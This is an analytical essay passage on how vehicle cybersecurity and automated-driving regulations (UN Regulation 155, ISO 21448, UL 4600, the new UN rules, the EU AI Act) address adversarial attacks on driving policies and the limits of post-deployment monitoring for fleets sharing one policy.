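Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that considers the threats listed in an annex, and its procedures must also consider "other relevant threats". The latter requirement covers attacks that aren't on the list, but leaves the manufacturer to find them. An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored a listed threat, but it cannot realistically refuse approval over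 a threat that nobody has identified.

The authority also tests a vehicle of the type, mainly to check that the manufacturer has installed the protective measures it documented. It tests by sampling and focuses on the highest risks. Authorities must tell one another what minimum levels they use, but the regulation does not specify what share of attacks a driving policy must withstand.

It's also unclear how far Regulation 155 applies beyond the car's own electronics. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". False messages on the car's internal network clearly fit that definition. A sticker on a stop sign or an innocent-looking manoeuvre by another car might not, since neither touches the vehicle's components.

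ISO 21448 comes closest to describing the problem. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers are supposed to shrink the area of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable, for example through long test drives and analysis of the sensors' weaknesses. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, so it covers a worn lane marking that misleads the camera but probably not one that looks identical to the camera and was painted by an attacker.

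Under UL 4600, the safety case must state what the developers assumed, and the manufacturer tracks indicators that would show when an assumption has failed. For example, if the case assumes that the two sensors rarely disagree, a rise in disagreements is a warning. An indicator can reveal an attack that nobody anticipated, but only if the attack affects something the manufacturer measures.

The new UN rules require automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human's, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Like certified control, this benchmark doesn't depend on a list of attacks. A competent person wouldn't steer into oncoming traffic because of a patch on the road, so a policy that does so fails the benchmark whether or not anyone knew of the patch. But manufacturers demonstrate performance through simulations, track tests and road trials,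 and somebody has to choose what to include in them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a similar combination of tests, a safety case and later monitoring in the parallel text for countries such as the United States and China.

The UN regulation is not in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. More than a fifth of the participating countries would have to object to stop it. Officials are still working on how to interpret it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists draft guidance on evidence that was due for further revision in September 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA welcomes the rules but regards them as the start of a developing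 framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

The EU AI Act's robustness requirement applies to cars only indirectly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should address where appropriate. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts type-approved vehicles from Article 15 and instead requires the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes later vehicle rules on AI safety components. Even for the systems it does cover, Article 15 requires suitable measures rather than a particular test result.

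Berghoff and colleagues argued in 2021 for compulsory test criteria covering both random changes and deliberate attacks. Such criteria would let buyers compare vehicles, which the present rules don't do. They would also give manufacturers a fixed target to train against, unless the authority kept part of the test hidden.

### First use, and a fleet that shares one policy

Supporters of the current approach could reply that a manufacturer doesn't need a complete list of attacks if it keeps looking for new ones and repairs each weakness it finds. Regulation 155 is fairly demanding about this monitoring. It must be continual, include vehicles already on the road and be able to detect attacks by analysing the vehicles' own data. Manufacturers must also respond to serious threats within a "reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days.

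Monitoring and fast repair reduce the harm from a new attack. Suppose that a manufacturer takes 30 days to recognise a series of crashes as an attack, 20 to develop and test a repair, and 10 to install it in every car. Halving each step cuts the exposure from 60 days to 30. But the first victim crashes before any of this begins, so monitoring can't supply the missing guarantee, described in the circular argument, that attacks will fail. It can only limit how long a successful attack keeps working.

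The first stage may also be the slowest, because some attacks leave no trace. A log that records only what the car detected will show an ordinary stop sign where there was none. A camera recording would help if the car stored it and somebody had a reason to look at it. A repair can also weaken existing protection, as retraining sometimes does with image classifiers, so a careful manufacturer has to repeat its earlier tests before sending out the update.

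Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to cover the period after production stops, until no vehicle of the type is still in use. GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2026 request for guidance on the legal basis for such obligations and on which authority they concern. These obligations matter most for old cars, because attackers have had the longest time to study their driving policies.

Monitoring helps least when many cars fail at once. If each of 1,000 human drivers independently has a 1 per cent chance of being tricked into a crash, about ten will crash. If 1,000 cars share one policy, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the trick works on that policy, the expected number of crashes is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 cars crash. A manufacturer that learns from the first crash can prevent many of the others only if the crashes are spread out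 over time.

Physical attacks are somewhat harder to spread across a whole fleet, because a sticker affects only the cars that pass it and an attacker would need many stickers or helpers. But fleets are growing, and the Korea Herald cites a forecast of between 700,000 and three million robotaxis by 2035. An operator that suspects an attack could stop every car much faster than it could repair the software, and keep them stopped until engineers find the cause. This would strand passengers and block roads, however, and an attacker who learned that a few suspicious crashes were enough to stop the fleet could do considerable damage without finding an attack that works on the other cars.
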